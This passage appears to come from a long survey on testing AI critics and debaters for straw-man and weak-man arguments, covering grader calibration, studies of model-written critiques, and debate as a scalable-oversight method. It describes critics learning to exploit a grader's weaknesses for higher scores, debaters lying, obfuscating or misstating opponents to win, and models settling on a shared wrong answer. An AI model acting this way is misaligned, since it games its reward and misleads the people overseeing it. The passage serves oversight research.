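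The results can be used to correct a straw-man rate. Let *s* be the share of planted straw men that the grader catches, *f* the share of fair objections that it wrongly marks, and *q* the share that it marks in the real test. If the true rate is *r*, then q = s × r + f × (1 − r), so

r = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader catches 40 of 50 planted straw men and wrongly marks 10 of 100 fair objections. If it then marks 15% of a critic's objections, the corrected estimate of the critic's straw man rate is (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 7%. About three fifths of the marked objections were false alarms. But with only 100 fair objections, the grader's true false-alarm rate could easily be 4% or 16%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 14%. A useful estimate needs several hundred fair objections. Planted straw men may also be cruder than real ones, in which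 case the grader misses more of the real ones and the critic's true rate is higher than the corrected rate.

To test how much style affects the grader's scores, one person can rewrite a few dozen worthless critiques to sound confident and well organised, and some good ones in plain, clumsy prose, without changing the points they make. Another person should confirm that the points are the same. The scores should barely change, and if the polished critiques score higher than the originals, the grader is rewarding style. Cutting critiques to half their length while keeping the main objection similarly tests whether the grader favours long answers.

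The grader should come from a different model family than the critic, because models may favour text that resembles their own. Using two graders from different companies is better. In the study of photographs, Claude Opus 5 agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 86% of pairs but with GPT-4o on only 52%. When graders disagree, the tester should send the disputed cases to a person. Agreement is weaker evidence about whether the grades are right, since graders from several families preferred GPT-4.1's speeches and may all have had the same bias.

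Any check of a grader is no longer valid once a critic has been trained to score well with it. The team that trained the Qwen grader wants to use such graders to train critics, and expects the critics to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of reasoning better. An untrained critic may occasionally use a phrase that raises its grade undeservedly, but training will make it do so regularly. Experts therefore need to rate a new sample of the trained critic's work, including some of the critiques with the highest grades, where the grader's mistakes are most likely. If the grader's average has risen from 0.5 to 0.7 while the experts' has stayed at 0.4, the critic has learned to get higher grades without writing better critiques.

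## What studies have found about critiques written by models

Since 2022, researchers have tested models' critiques of summaries, code, research papers, forum posts and philosophical arguments. Most of these studies measure whether a critique is good overall, and very few measure whether it attacks what the position depends on. Most of the critics tested were models from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 probably write much better critiques, but it is less clear that they choose better targets.

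### Errors in summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues trained models on human critiques, and the models' critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, both ordinary mistakes and ones planted to mislead. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the models could sometimes recognise a bad answer without producing a critique that explained what was wrong with it. So a councillor can't conclude that the claim is sound just because a critic doesn't mention speed.

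McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied critiques of code rather than summaries. They trained a critic model at OpenAI using human ratings of critiques. To get code with known errors, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each bug as a reviewer would. On code with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also caught more bugs than programmers hired to review the code, and it found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless.

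The critic also reported bugs that did not exist and flagged trivial ones. When McAleese and colleagues made it write longer lists of problems, it caught more real bugs but raised more false alarms. People who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

Reporting an imaginary bug is the closest thing in programming to attacking a straw man, because the critic objects to something the program doesn't do. But a programmer who doubts the critic can run the code, while a councillor can only check the criticism against the proposal.

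Researchers often use planted errors because they are easy to score. If someone edits an airline's booking program so that it sells one seat too many on every flight, a grader can just check whether the critique mentions the altered line, without having to decide how serious the bug is or whether a better critique was possible.

Scoring a critic's choice of objection is harder, because the grader has to compare it with other objections the critic could have raised. "Buses lose most of their time at the traffic lights" may look like the best objection to a proposed bus lane until someone points out that the city plans to close the street next year. Two graders who think of different alternatives will score the same critique differently, and there is no answer key to show which score is right.

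Planted errors are also a weak test of priorities when a critic can list twenty problems, since the critic passes even if it lists the planted error last.

### Reviews of scientific papers

Research papers make many claims, so their reviews should show which claims critics choose to dispute. In 2025, Ou and colleagues tested whether four models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, could identify the disputed claims. They gave each model a human reviewer's criticism, the paper and a list of the paper's claims, and asked for up to three claims that the criticism disputed. On the five reviews that several experts had labelled, the experts agreed little with each other, and every model agreed with them even less.

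This is the reverse of the critic's task, since the model starts with an objection and has to find the claim it disputes. Still, a model that can't identify the claim somebody else's objection disputes may also fail to detect when its own objection doesn't address the claim it is meant to dispute.

Next, the models had to find a weakness in a given claim on their own. GPT-4o judged whether each weakness was the same as one a human reviewer had raised about that claim. Between 80% and 86% of the weaknesses they found were different, and 5% to 9% were the same. These percentages don't show that the models were wrong, because a different objection can be just as good and two human reviewers would often disagree too. But when Ou and colleagues read the models' attempts, they found them overly generic. One attempt was that a claim lacked "precise evidence", with no mention of what evidence was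 missing. Some attempts misrepresented the paper by stating that it didn't discuss the claim at all.

The models were much better at labelling an objection than at producing one. When o1 read a reviewer's criticism and labelled whether it concerned novelty, its agreement with an expert was 94.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. When o1 had to find a weakness itself and label it, agreement fell to 12.8. These results don't show how well models choose which claim to attack, because the models were given the claim.

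In a smaller experiment, Ou and colleagues asked the models to make human criticisms more specific. Two judges compared 20 originals with each model's rewrites, without knowing which was which, and mostly saw no clear improvement. One reviewer had quoted a disputed claim and given its line number. GPT-4o's rewrite dropped the line number and the quotation marks, so the authors would have had to search for the claim. The judges preferred o3-mini's rewrite in 30% of cases, but found that it had changed the meaning in 17.5%. A company that uses a model to polish its critiques should therefore recheck what the polished versions attribute to the writer.

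In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (September 2026), Yang, Thelwall and He made a much larger comparison, though with a fairly small open model from 2025, Gemma3-27B. They took 46,748 human reviews of 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that makes its reviews public, and had Gemma review each paper once. They split the reviews into separate points, and Gemma labelled what each point was about and how the reviewer argued for it.

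Yang and colleagues call a weakness *high-order* if it concerns a paper's ideas, assumptions, significance or awareness of its own limits, rather than its facts or procedures. They also score *argument depth* from 1 to 5. A bare assertion gets 1, a criticism with evidence gets 2, and one that explains why the evidence counts against the paper gets 3. Criticisms that add wider support or deal with a counterargument get 4 or 5.

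For 600 of the papers, they also gave Gemma an "expert" prompt with instructions to consider things such as the importance of the research and whether the evidence fitted the claims. The table gives the averages for those papers.

| | Human reviewers | Gemma, plain prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-order weaknesses | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Argument depth (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
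| Questions that suggest a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

The expert prompt greatly changed how Gemma argued but had only a slight effect on which points it criticized. Telling a critic to think like an expert may therefore do little to improve its choice of points. A councillor would probably still find the more elaborate critiques more convincing, even if they addressed much the same points as before.

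The figures for argument depth should be treated with some caution. When people checked 150 of the labelled weaknesses, they agreed with Gemma only 65% of the time about whether a criticism contained real reasoning, a Cohen's kappa of 0.31. Another open model, Qwen3-32B, reached a kappa of 0.73 on the same question. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen to write the reviews, label them or both, most of the differences between people's reviews and Gemma's with the plain prompt stayed in the same direction.

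Percentages can also mislead here because they don't show how many weaknesses each reviewer listed. Across the whole collection, human reviews averaged about 7 weaknesses and Gemma reviews about 13. If 45% of the human reviewer's points and 38% of Gemma's are high-order, the human raises about three high-order points and four others, while Gemma raises about five high-order points and eight others. With the expert prompt, Gemma listed only seven or eight weaknesses, about three of them high-order, so on this rough calculation its selection looked much like a human reviewer's.

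A high-order critique also doesn't necessarily address a central claim. Objecting that the Mill Street proposal "does not define what it means by quiet" would be a conceptual point about something that hardly matters. The critique about traffic lights and ticket sales is about facts, but it attacks the main reason for the bus lane. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much each paper depended on the claims that the critiques attacked.

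Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, counted scientific terms, such as the names of methods, tasks and metrics, in reviews of 1,683 conference papers. GPT-4o, one of the five models they tested, used 59% fewer of these terms than human reviewers when it listed weaknesses. The human reviewers also used 50% more terms for weak papers than for good ones, while GPT-4o used only 5.7% more. GPT-4o apparently wrote about as much criticism of good papers as of weak ones. A critic that does this is likely to fill its reviews of good papers with minor complaints. But counting terms can't show whether an objection is sound or important, since a reviewer can refute a paper by naming one faulty measurement.

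Liang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 commented on the implications of research about seven times as often as people did, and on its novelty less than a tenth as often. Li, Qin and Liu Sheng (2025) cite these figures in *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* as evidence of limited insight. Novelty can decide whether a conference accepts a paper, so GPT-4 seems to have neglected an important subject. But Guo found that the newer Claude models of 2026 question novelty in about half of their reviews or more.

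Li, Qin and Liu Sheng asked Google's Gemini to summarise, compare, score and reflect on 246 articles from leading information systems journals. Its summaries were acceptable, but its reflections were "hardly insightful", and the human evaluation was consistent with the automatic measures. The test was demanding because reviewers and editors had presumably dealt with the obvious faults before publication. A lack of insight also doesn't mean that the reflections missed the articles' main claims, since an objection can address a paper's main claim and still be too familiar to teach an expert anything.

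### Everyday arguments

People argue more loosely on forums than in journals, so a critic has to work harder to find out what they mean. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of argument tasks, includes a small test using 50 arguments from ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Four open models with up to 32 billion parameters each wrote two counterarguments to every post, one from a version trained on that task and one from a version trained only on other tasks.

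Three freelance annotators rated the 400 counterarguments from 1 to 5. The best model, Mistral-22b, averaged 3.49 for countering the post but 2.67 for relevance. All four models scored lower on relevance than on countering under both kinds of training.

One possible reason is that the models opposed the writer's conclusion without answering the writer's reasons, as in the objection that shops on Mill Street would lose customers. The models may also have included irrelevant facts from the Wikipedia passages they received as supporting material. We can't tell from the ratings which happened more often.

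In *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) asked models for questions instead of counterarguments. For example, if someone argues that you don't need sunscreen today because they were fine without it yesterday, a useful question is whether today's weather will be similar. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote three questions about each of 34 passages from debates and online discussions. An automatic method then matched the questions to ones that people had already labelled as useful, unhelpful or invalid.

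Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 57% useful questions, compared with 42% for the weakest model. These scores probably understate how well the models would do on ordinary text, because Calvo Figueras and Agerri reserved for the test the passages whose questions were most evenly divided between good and bad. They also counted a question as a failure if it matched none of the labelled ones.

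A question counted as useful if its answer could challenge any of the arguments in the passage. Passages in the full dataset contain about three arguments each, so a model could get a perfect score by asking only about the least important argument in each passage, and thus producing nothing but weak men.

The study also found that two Qwen models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly asked what evidence supports a particular claim. Claude produced more useful questions this way because it chose better claims to ask about. Two critics can thus write nearly identical questions that differ only in the claim they examine. For example, "What evidence supports the claim that buses would run a quarter faster?" tests the Mill Street proposal, while the same question about noise hardly tests it. The benchmark would probably count both as useful.

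### Telling a critic which premise to attack

*LLM DEBATE OPPONENT* (Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better instructions could help a critic that doesn't choose good targets by itself. It comes closer than the other studies to measuring how well a critic chooses its targets. The researchers were building an opponent for students learning to debate, after middle-school pupils had beaten an earlier version based on GPT-3.5.

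In one study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B countered 100 arguments from a debating website. With a plain prompt, a model wrote its counterargument directly. In the most elaborate procedure, the model first listed the argument's premises, including unstated ones. It then chose one to attack, using a definition of a *critical* premise that the researchers had developed with debate experts, before writing the counterargument. The simpler procedures left out the unstated premises, or both those and the definition.

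Debate experts and GPT-4o ranked the resulting counterarguments to 40 of the arguments by how critical the attacked premise was. Counterarguments from the plain prompt ranked near the top in 80% of cases, compared with 76% for the most elaborate procedure and 59% for the procedure without the definition. The experts agreed only weakly on the rankings, so the difference between 80% and 76% means little, but the extra steps clearly didn't produce the improvement one might expect.

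The instructions worked better when the model did everything in one response. With the plain prompt, 55% of the counterarguments ranked near the top. Adding the definition and the reminder about unstated premises raised that to 70%, while telling the model to attack a stated premise, without defining a good one, lowered it to 38%. GPT-4o judged all the counterarguments and had written a third of them, so these figures need confirmation from human judges. If they hold up, telling a critic what makes a premise worth attacking works better than only telling it to attack one.

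Ozaki and colleagues think that working in separate steps does worse partly because a bad choice of premise undermines every later step. In an earlier study by the same team, experts agreed with 79% of the premises that GPT-4 picked as good points to attack, compared with 62% for a simple baseline. Experts would still reject about one in five of GPT-4's choices.

Raters also had to rank attacks on premises that were important and poorly explained above attacks on minor or well-defended ones. A test of aim should score a premise's importance separately from how well it was defended, because under this ranking a critic who attacks the main reason for a position may rank low if the writer defended that reason well.

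A critic that looks for unstated premises may also attribute to the writer a premise the writer doesn't hold. Ozaki and colleagues give the example of somebody who wants to abolish homework because it infringes on free time. They suggest that a strong reply would challenge the hidden premise that free time is more productive. But people who want children to have free time need not think it productive. They may want children to rest or play, and could reject the premise without changing their argument. A grader who records what a critique attributes to the writer would therefore have to mark this premise as absent.

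Ozaki and colleagues warn that models sometimes make up premises that the original argument never implied. A reply that attacks such a premise is a straw man, even though it looks like an attack on the argument's foundations. The paper's ranking could reward such replies, because an invented premise may seem important and will look undefended.

### When the weakest premise is the right target

Some systems look for the premise that is easiest to attack. Alshomary (2023), in *Audience-Aware Argument Generation*, developed methods that infer an argument's conclusion and weak premises, then use them to write a counterargument. Alshomary reports that this made the counterarguments more effective. The approach draws on Walton's distinction between attacking an argument's conclusion, its premises, and the step from the premises to the conclusion.

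Whether a critic should attack the weakest premise depends on how the premises support the conclusion. Suppose a position has two statistically independent premises, one with a 70% chance of being true and the other with a 20% chance. If the conclusion needs both, an attack on either has a centrality of 1, so the critic should attack the weaker one, which is easier to refute.

If either premise would be enough, the conclusion's chance of being established is

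1 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.76

Refuting the weak premise now leaves a 70% chance, so the attack has a centrality of (0.76 − 0.70) / 0.76, or about 0.08. Refuting the strong premise leaves a 20% chance, which gives a centrality of about 0.74. If the critic succeeds whenever a premise is false, it has an 80% chance of refuting the weak premise and a 30% chance of refuting the strong one. Multiplying each chance by the attack's centrality gives about 0.06 for the weak premise and 0.22 for the strong one, so attacking the strong premise still scores higher even though it is harder to refute.

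A system that always looks for the weakest premise will choose well when the conclusion needs every premise, but badly when each premise supports the conclusion on its own. In the second case it will tend to produce weak men. An example in Alshomary's thesis shows both patterns in one short argument. A student argues in an essay that raising the school leaving age promotes equal opportunities. One reason the student gives is that giving everyone the same time at school promotes equality. The other is that parents who left school young are more likely to have children who leave early, and that keeping all children in school longer would help to break this cycle.

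The argument about the cycle needs both of its premises, so it fails if a critic shows that staying longer at school doesn't change what the next generation does, however strong the evidence about parents is. The argument that equal schooling promotes equality would survive. The refutation is a good criticism of the argument about the cycle, but it becomes a weak man if the critic presents it as a refutation of the whole essay.

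To tell these cases apart, a system has to judge each premise and also work out how the premises depend on each other. GPT-4o often failed to work out these dependencies in the tests by Gemechu and colleagues.

### Philosophical arguments

The experts who built LMCA have read several hundred model-written critiques, many of them about philosophical positions. In their 2025 paper, Cooper and colleagues describe these critiques as "disproportionately weak", but because of how they selected the critiques, this doesn't show how often a model's first attempt is bad.

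The difference between models and people may also be smaller than the phrase suggests. Models wrote 58 of the 100 worthless critiques in the test set from *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*. If models wrote about half of all the critiques in that test set, as they did in the 2025 dataset, they were only slightly over-represented among the worthless ones.

Cooper and colleagues also observed that models occasionally seem to make a correct point "by accident". The critique opens with a good objection, but the rest shows that the model didn't understand it. In one case, the example that followed the objection was so wrong that the critique would have been clearer without the example.

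Such a critique of the Mill Street proposal might read: "The proposal ignores other causes of delay. For instance, buses also have to slow down in heavy rain." The first sentence begins the best objection to the claim about speed, but the example doesn't support it. Rain would slow the buses equally with or without the lane, so it gives no reason to think the lane would help less than promised.

Cooper's team disagreed about how much credit to give for an accidental point, and the same problem arises in testing whether a critic addresses the strongest version of an argument. A critic whose opening sentence names that version, but whose reasons don't clearly address it, will pass if graders go by the opening sentence and probably fail if they go by the reasons. Grading by the reasons is better for most purposes, since a judge who can't evaluate the position alone needs them and not just a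 hint about where to look. But an expert grader might complete the objection without noticing that the critic had failed to.

For the same reason, experts may be too generous to model-written critiques when the best objection is well known. Cooper and colleagues point out that readers can easily read a simple, obvious point into a vague text, but much less easily a sophisticated argument. They suggest using positions whose good critiques must convey a lot of information, which is another reason to keep famous arguments out of a test of aim.

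### How much these results say about aim

The studies differ so much in material and method that their scores can't be combined. Almost none recorded how important the attacked claim was to the position.

| Study | Critics | What the study measured | Evidence about the choice of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | Models trained on human critiques | Flaws that people found with the critiques | None |
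| McAleese and colleagues, 2024 | A GPT-4 model trained on human ratings | Bugs caught, false alarms, human preference | Little; it shows false alarms and trivial complaints |
| Ou and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini, o1 | Matching objections to claims; finding weaknesses in a given claim | Indirect; the models did not choose the claim |
| Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o and four others | Scientific terms, similarity to the paper | None |
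| Li, Qin and Liu Sheng, 2025 | Gemini | Insight and consistency | None |
| Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025 | Eleven models | Questions that could challenge any argument in a passage | One observation about Claude's choice of claims |
| Ozaki and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | Rankings by how critical the attacked premise was | Direct, but small and with weak agreement |
| Cooper and colleagues, 2025 | Various models | Centrality, strength and overall quality | Centrality scores, for hand-picked critiques |
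| Ajjour and colleagues, 2026 | Four open models | Countering, relevance, argumentativeness | Indirect |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-32B | Subject and structure of each point | Indirect |

A critic could score low in these studies because it doesn't work out what a text depends on, or because it finds the right target but has nothing specific to say about it. We would expect the first fault to produce generic complaints about research papers, counterarguments with little relevance, and reviews that barely change with the quality of the paper, but the second could produce them too. The critic who wrote that a bus driver finds the parked cars no trouble chose the right target but gave almost no evidence, and would probably have done badly in most of these studies. A company that wants to improve its critic needs to know which fault the critic has, because better instructions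 about targets won't supply missing evidence.

There is even less evidence that models attack straw men. Models sometimes deny that a paper discusses a claim it does discuss, or invent premises, but none of the studies in the table reports how often a critique attacks something the writer never said. It is therefore only a reasonable guess, based on their other faults, that AI critics prefer easy targets to important ones. The one study that ranked targets directly found that plain prompts did about as well as an elaborate search for the critical premise, but it did not compare the models with human debaters.

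Studies of newer models, such as the one by Zubeldia and colleagues, mostly test whether the models find errors. As models get better at this, their choice of what to criticize could matter more. A critic that finds thirty flaws has to decide which to mention first, and a busy reader may not read past that one.

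## Testing debaters, whose opponents can answer back

A critic that attacks a weaker argument than the one actually made often goes uncorrected because nobody replies, but a debater has an opponent who can object. If one side attacks a car ban that nobody proposed, the other side can point this out, and the judge can check the proposal. The side that invented the ban should then lose, and debaters who want to win should learn not to misrepresent their opponents. If this argument is right, debate corrects straw men by itself, and testers hardly need to look for them.

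### What a correction requires

Irving and colleagues don't discuss straw men, but several rules in their 2018 proposal support the argument. The debaters should be about equally capable, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. The simplest way to ensure this is to have one model play both sides. The judge should punish misleading statements that the opponent exposes, even if the debate then fails to settle the original question. Debaters also choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend a claim it thinks is false.

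For a correction to work under these rules, the misrepresented debater has to notice the straw man, have room to reply, and convince the judge. If each condition is met 80% of the time when the earlier ones are, corrections succeed in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of cases. About half of straw men would then go uncorrected, unless the judge spotted them unaided.

A short debate about Mill Street shows what a successful correction can and can't do. One model argues for the bus lane and another for keeping the parking, taking turns, and each speaks twice. The bus lane debater opens with the proposal's own case, which is that buses would run a quarter faster, most people on the street travel by bus, and the street would be a little quieter. The parking debater answers that its opponent wants cars off Mill Street, which would stop nurses from driving to their patients, and adds that buses are loud when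 they pull away. The bus lane debater replies that cars could still use the street, because the proposal removes only the parking. The parking debater then drops the claim that cars would be banned and argues that a nurse who can't park near a patient's door can't make the visit by car. The councillor judging the debate votes to keep the parking.

The correction pushed the debater defending the parking from an invented objection to a fair one close to it, which a critic working alone would have had no reason to find. But nobody disputed that buses would run a quarter faster, so the main reason for the lane still has no answer.

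The original rules do little about this. In competitive debating between people, a team loses marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues deliberately drop that penalty, since under their rule exposing one flaw is enough to win. On Mill Street each side exposed a flaw in something the other said, so the rule doesn't determine a winner. Debate therefore has some protection against straw men, but a debater can still win with a weak man unless the judge's instructions rule that out.

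### Whether the opponent notices

People may not notice when somebody distorts their view, though philosophers have mostly assumed that they do. Stevens quotes several who think a straw man can fool only an audience, since nobody can be persuaded that they meant something they didn't. But Stevens also describes Susan, who accepted her father's distorted account of why she left her job. People may also miss a distortion because they have forgotten their own reasoning. Those who have thought a matter through tend to remember the conclusion but forget the steps, because remembering every step takes effort. If somebody later offers them a distorted version of their reasons, they may have nothing to compare it with.

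An AI debater usually has the text in front of it, so forgetting is less of a problem. But it didn't write the position, so it has no memory of what the writer meant. If the opponent says that buses would cross the whole town a quarter faster, the debater defending the bus lane may accept that claim and spend its turns defending something impossible.

Distorted reasons may also be harder to catch than distorted conclusions. Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019) ran three experiments in French on how wording affects how readily people accept a straw man. In one, participants found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked a speaker's argument than when it attacked the speaker's standpoint. If models are similar, a debater will probably object to an invented car ban but could miss a small change to the claim about speed.

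Training could make debaters worse at noticing misstatements if their opponents stop making them. Irving and colleagues describe a similar possible cycle with lies, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to expose lies, and then one starts lying again and wins for a while.

A debater who does notice still has to prove that the position *doesn't* contain something, which can be hard, as a small experiment by Irving and colleagues illustrates. Two programs looked at a handwritten digit that the judge, another program, couldn't see. Each named a digit, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, although the judge was right only 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random. Most of the successful lies claimed that some other digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the debaters could reveal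 only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 has a line.

A debater who can only quote has the same handicap, because no sentence in the proposal says it isn't a car ban. The judge has to read the whole text to check, which is easy with three sentences and hard with a hundred pages. A simple rule would reverse the burden by requiring whoever attributes a claim to the other side to quote a sentence that makes or implies it. The debater arguing for the parking couldn't have quoted such a sentence for the car ban.

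### Whether there is room to reply

A debater's chance to misstate an opponent without being corrected depends on the order of speaking. In a sequential debate, the second speaker replies to the first speaker's argument in each round and has the last word. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that this format significantly favoured the second speaker. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters speak at once and see only the earlier rounds. This removes the second speaker's advantage, but it lets both debaters misstate each other in the final round without a reply.

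Debaters also have limited space to correct a misstatement. In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words, to keep the attention of human judges. "I proposed replacing the parking, not banning cars" takes eight words, but correcting a subtler misstatement could use up most of a turn. Testers could add a short final turn in which each debater may correct what the other attributed to it but may not add new arguments.

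Some evidence suggests that replies add little, at least in the tasks researchers have tried. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, judges who saw only the opening statements did about as well. This counts against the self-correction argument, because corrections happen in rebuttals. But the judges were checking programs and logic puzzles, where there is little to misrepresent and a critic can give an input that breaks the program. Rebuttals may matter more in an argument about a bus lane. They may also matter during training, which the study did not test.

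### Arguments that nobody can refute in time

Sometimes a debater is sure that the other side's argument is wrong and has plenty of room to say so, but still can't find the mistake. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can sometimes easily produce an argument that an equally capable opponent can't refute with any reasonable amount of work.

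Researchers have tried to solve this problem by changing the rules of the debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. Those rules suit a limited class of problems. A 2025 protocol called prover-estimator debate covers a larger class, in which problems divide into parts so that a few small errors don't overturn the whole. But it guarantees honest answers only on average across many questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, proved that a new protocol works on every individual question in that class.

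In their example, Alice defends a statistical assumption, and everybody agrees to accept it if most published papers in the field support it. She says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption should in fact fail, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of all the papers. Bob picks one at random from the two thirds she listed as supporting her. His chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least

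(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If he repeats this ten times, he catches her with a probability of at least 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can instead show that her claim is this fragile, and she loses.

These protocols catch errors in a debater's own case. They don't address what a debater says about the other side's case, and they take the human's judgment as given. But Bob has to choose from the claims Alice listed, which would help with straw men because he can't attack a car ban that isn't on the list. An ordinary debate could do the same by having each side number its claims and requiring the opponent to name the one it disputes.

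### When a debater has to defend the weaker side

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose their answers, but many experiments assign them. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, one of the two debaters always had to defend a false statement. The researchers also told debaters to keep their positions consistent, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards arguing the same position in different words.

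A debater on the wrong side may have no good answer to the other side's main reason. It may then attack a minor point because it has no better option, even if it recognizes what matters. Testers should therefore have each model argue both sides of every question and compare the results. This helps distinguish a model that avoids the main reason only when its side is hopeless from one that always avoids it.

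A debater's own beliefs may also matter. In their 2025 study, Carro and colleagues used 145 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question several times and in different words to find out which side each model took, then had the models debate with a weaker model as judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended the side they had taken beforehand. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for both sides, it rated the ones against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance. So the arguments that won debates weren't always the ones that looked best on their own. We can't tell which judge was better, because the questions have no known answers.

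Another approach is to let debaters concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave expert-level exam questions to pairs of models that disagreed about the answer. In every round, the models looked for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and each could keep its answer or adopt the other's. Weaker models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after debates in which neither model could concede.

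Looking for the crux is close to what we want from a debater, since it means finding the reason that matters most. But the higher accuracy may not come from better-informed judges. When the two models agree, the judge can do little but accept their answer, and Jiang and colleagues argue that accuracy then depends mainly on the models and only weakly on the judge. They also assume that the models follow the instructions in good faith. If both models settle on the same wrong answer, neither will argue against it.

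### Whether straw men persuade people

If straw men don't persuade judges, debaters gain nothing by using them, even when nobody corrects the misrepresentation. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026) summarises the results of the best-known experiment on this, by Bizer, Kozak and Holterman (2009). People read statements by two invented candidates for public office, and for some readers one statement contained a straw man. Some readers were told that the candidates were running in their own state, and others in a distant one.

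Across all readers, the straw man made no difference. But it helped the candidate who used it when the election was in a distant state, and had no effect when the election was in the reader's own. It also worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. (Younis reverses these findings when explaining one of the predictions, probably by mistake.) Bizer and colleagues concluded that a straw man is more persuasive when people aren't inclined to read carefully.

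Younis ran three further experiments with 200 people each. Participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misstated them, or didn't mention them, and gave the same argument for the other charity in every version. Each experiment measured a different outcome on scales from 1 to 7.

| What people rated | Misstatement compared with accurate restatement | Misstatement compared with no restatement |
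|---|---|---|
| Speaker B's trustworthiness | 0.39 lower | 0.35 lower |
| How reasonable the reply was | 0.74 lower | 0.67 lower |
| Persuasion, and choice of charity | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Readers thought less of a speaker who misstated the opponent, but were about as likely to side with that speaker as with one who didn't. This is worrying for debate because training rewards a debater for winning the verdict, not for seeming trustworthy. Going by these results, misstating the opponent would not lower its reward. Restating the opponent accurately didn't help either, compared with ignoring the opponent.

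The experiments differ from a debate in important ways. Speaker B misstated A's arguments but never attacked the misstated version, so these weren't complete straw men. Speaker A never got to reply, though most readers could probably spot the misstatements without a reply. In a preliminary test, a separate group rated the misstatements 2.54 out of 7 for accuracy and the faithful versions 4.88. A subtler distortion might not have reduced readers' trust in the speaker. Younis also points out that a distortion can have delayed effects. For instance, its target may end up defending what they said earlier instead of arguing for their view.

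The difference between the near and distant elections matters when choosing judges. A paid stranger who reads debates about somebody else's bus lane resembles a voter in the distant state, while a councillor who has to face the residents of Mill Street is closer to the voter at home. Tests with paid strangers may therefore overestimate how well straw men work on the people who will use a debate.

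Judges' politics may matter too. Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024), in *Fallacies and biases*, had people read political exchanges in which the second speaker always used a straw man. Half of the straw men fitted the reader's ideology and half went against it. Readers rated the arguments, took a memory test and were interviewed. Seremeta and colleagues conclude that rating a political argument is distinct from being able to identify the fallacy in it. A tester should therefore ask judges both who won and what each side claimed.

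### What debate experiments have measured

The early experiments gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did here. They also dropped the original rule that a debater caught lying automatically loses, so their study is little evidence of how well that rule works. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used hidden texts, and found that judges were more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. But a judge who can't see the text benefits from any debater who quotes it, whether or not the debaters engage with each other. Newer experiments mostly let judges see everything the debaters see.

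In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o argued both sides over three rounds in the debates, or only one side in the consultancies, and the judges could ask questions. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

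The abstract reports gains from debate of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, but these figures are the differences in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. The difference for sceptical judges could easily be due to chance. Debate itself raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The mainstream judges' figure is larger because consultancy reduced their accuracy from 63% to 56%. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates.

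In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran five experiments in which 507 people each judged one debate on a little-known scientific or technological topic, such as supersonic aircraft policy. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic, which is why accuracy was low at the start.

| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
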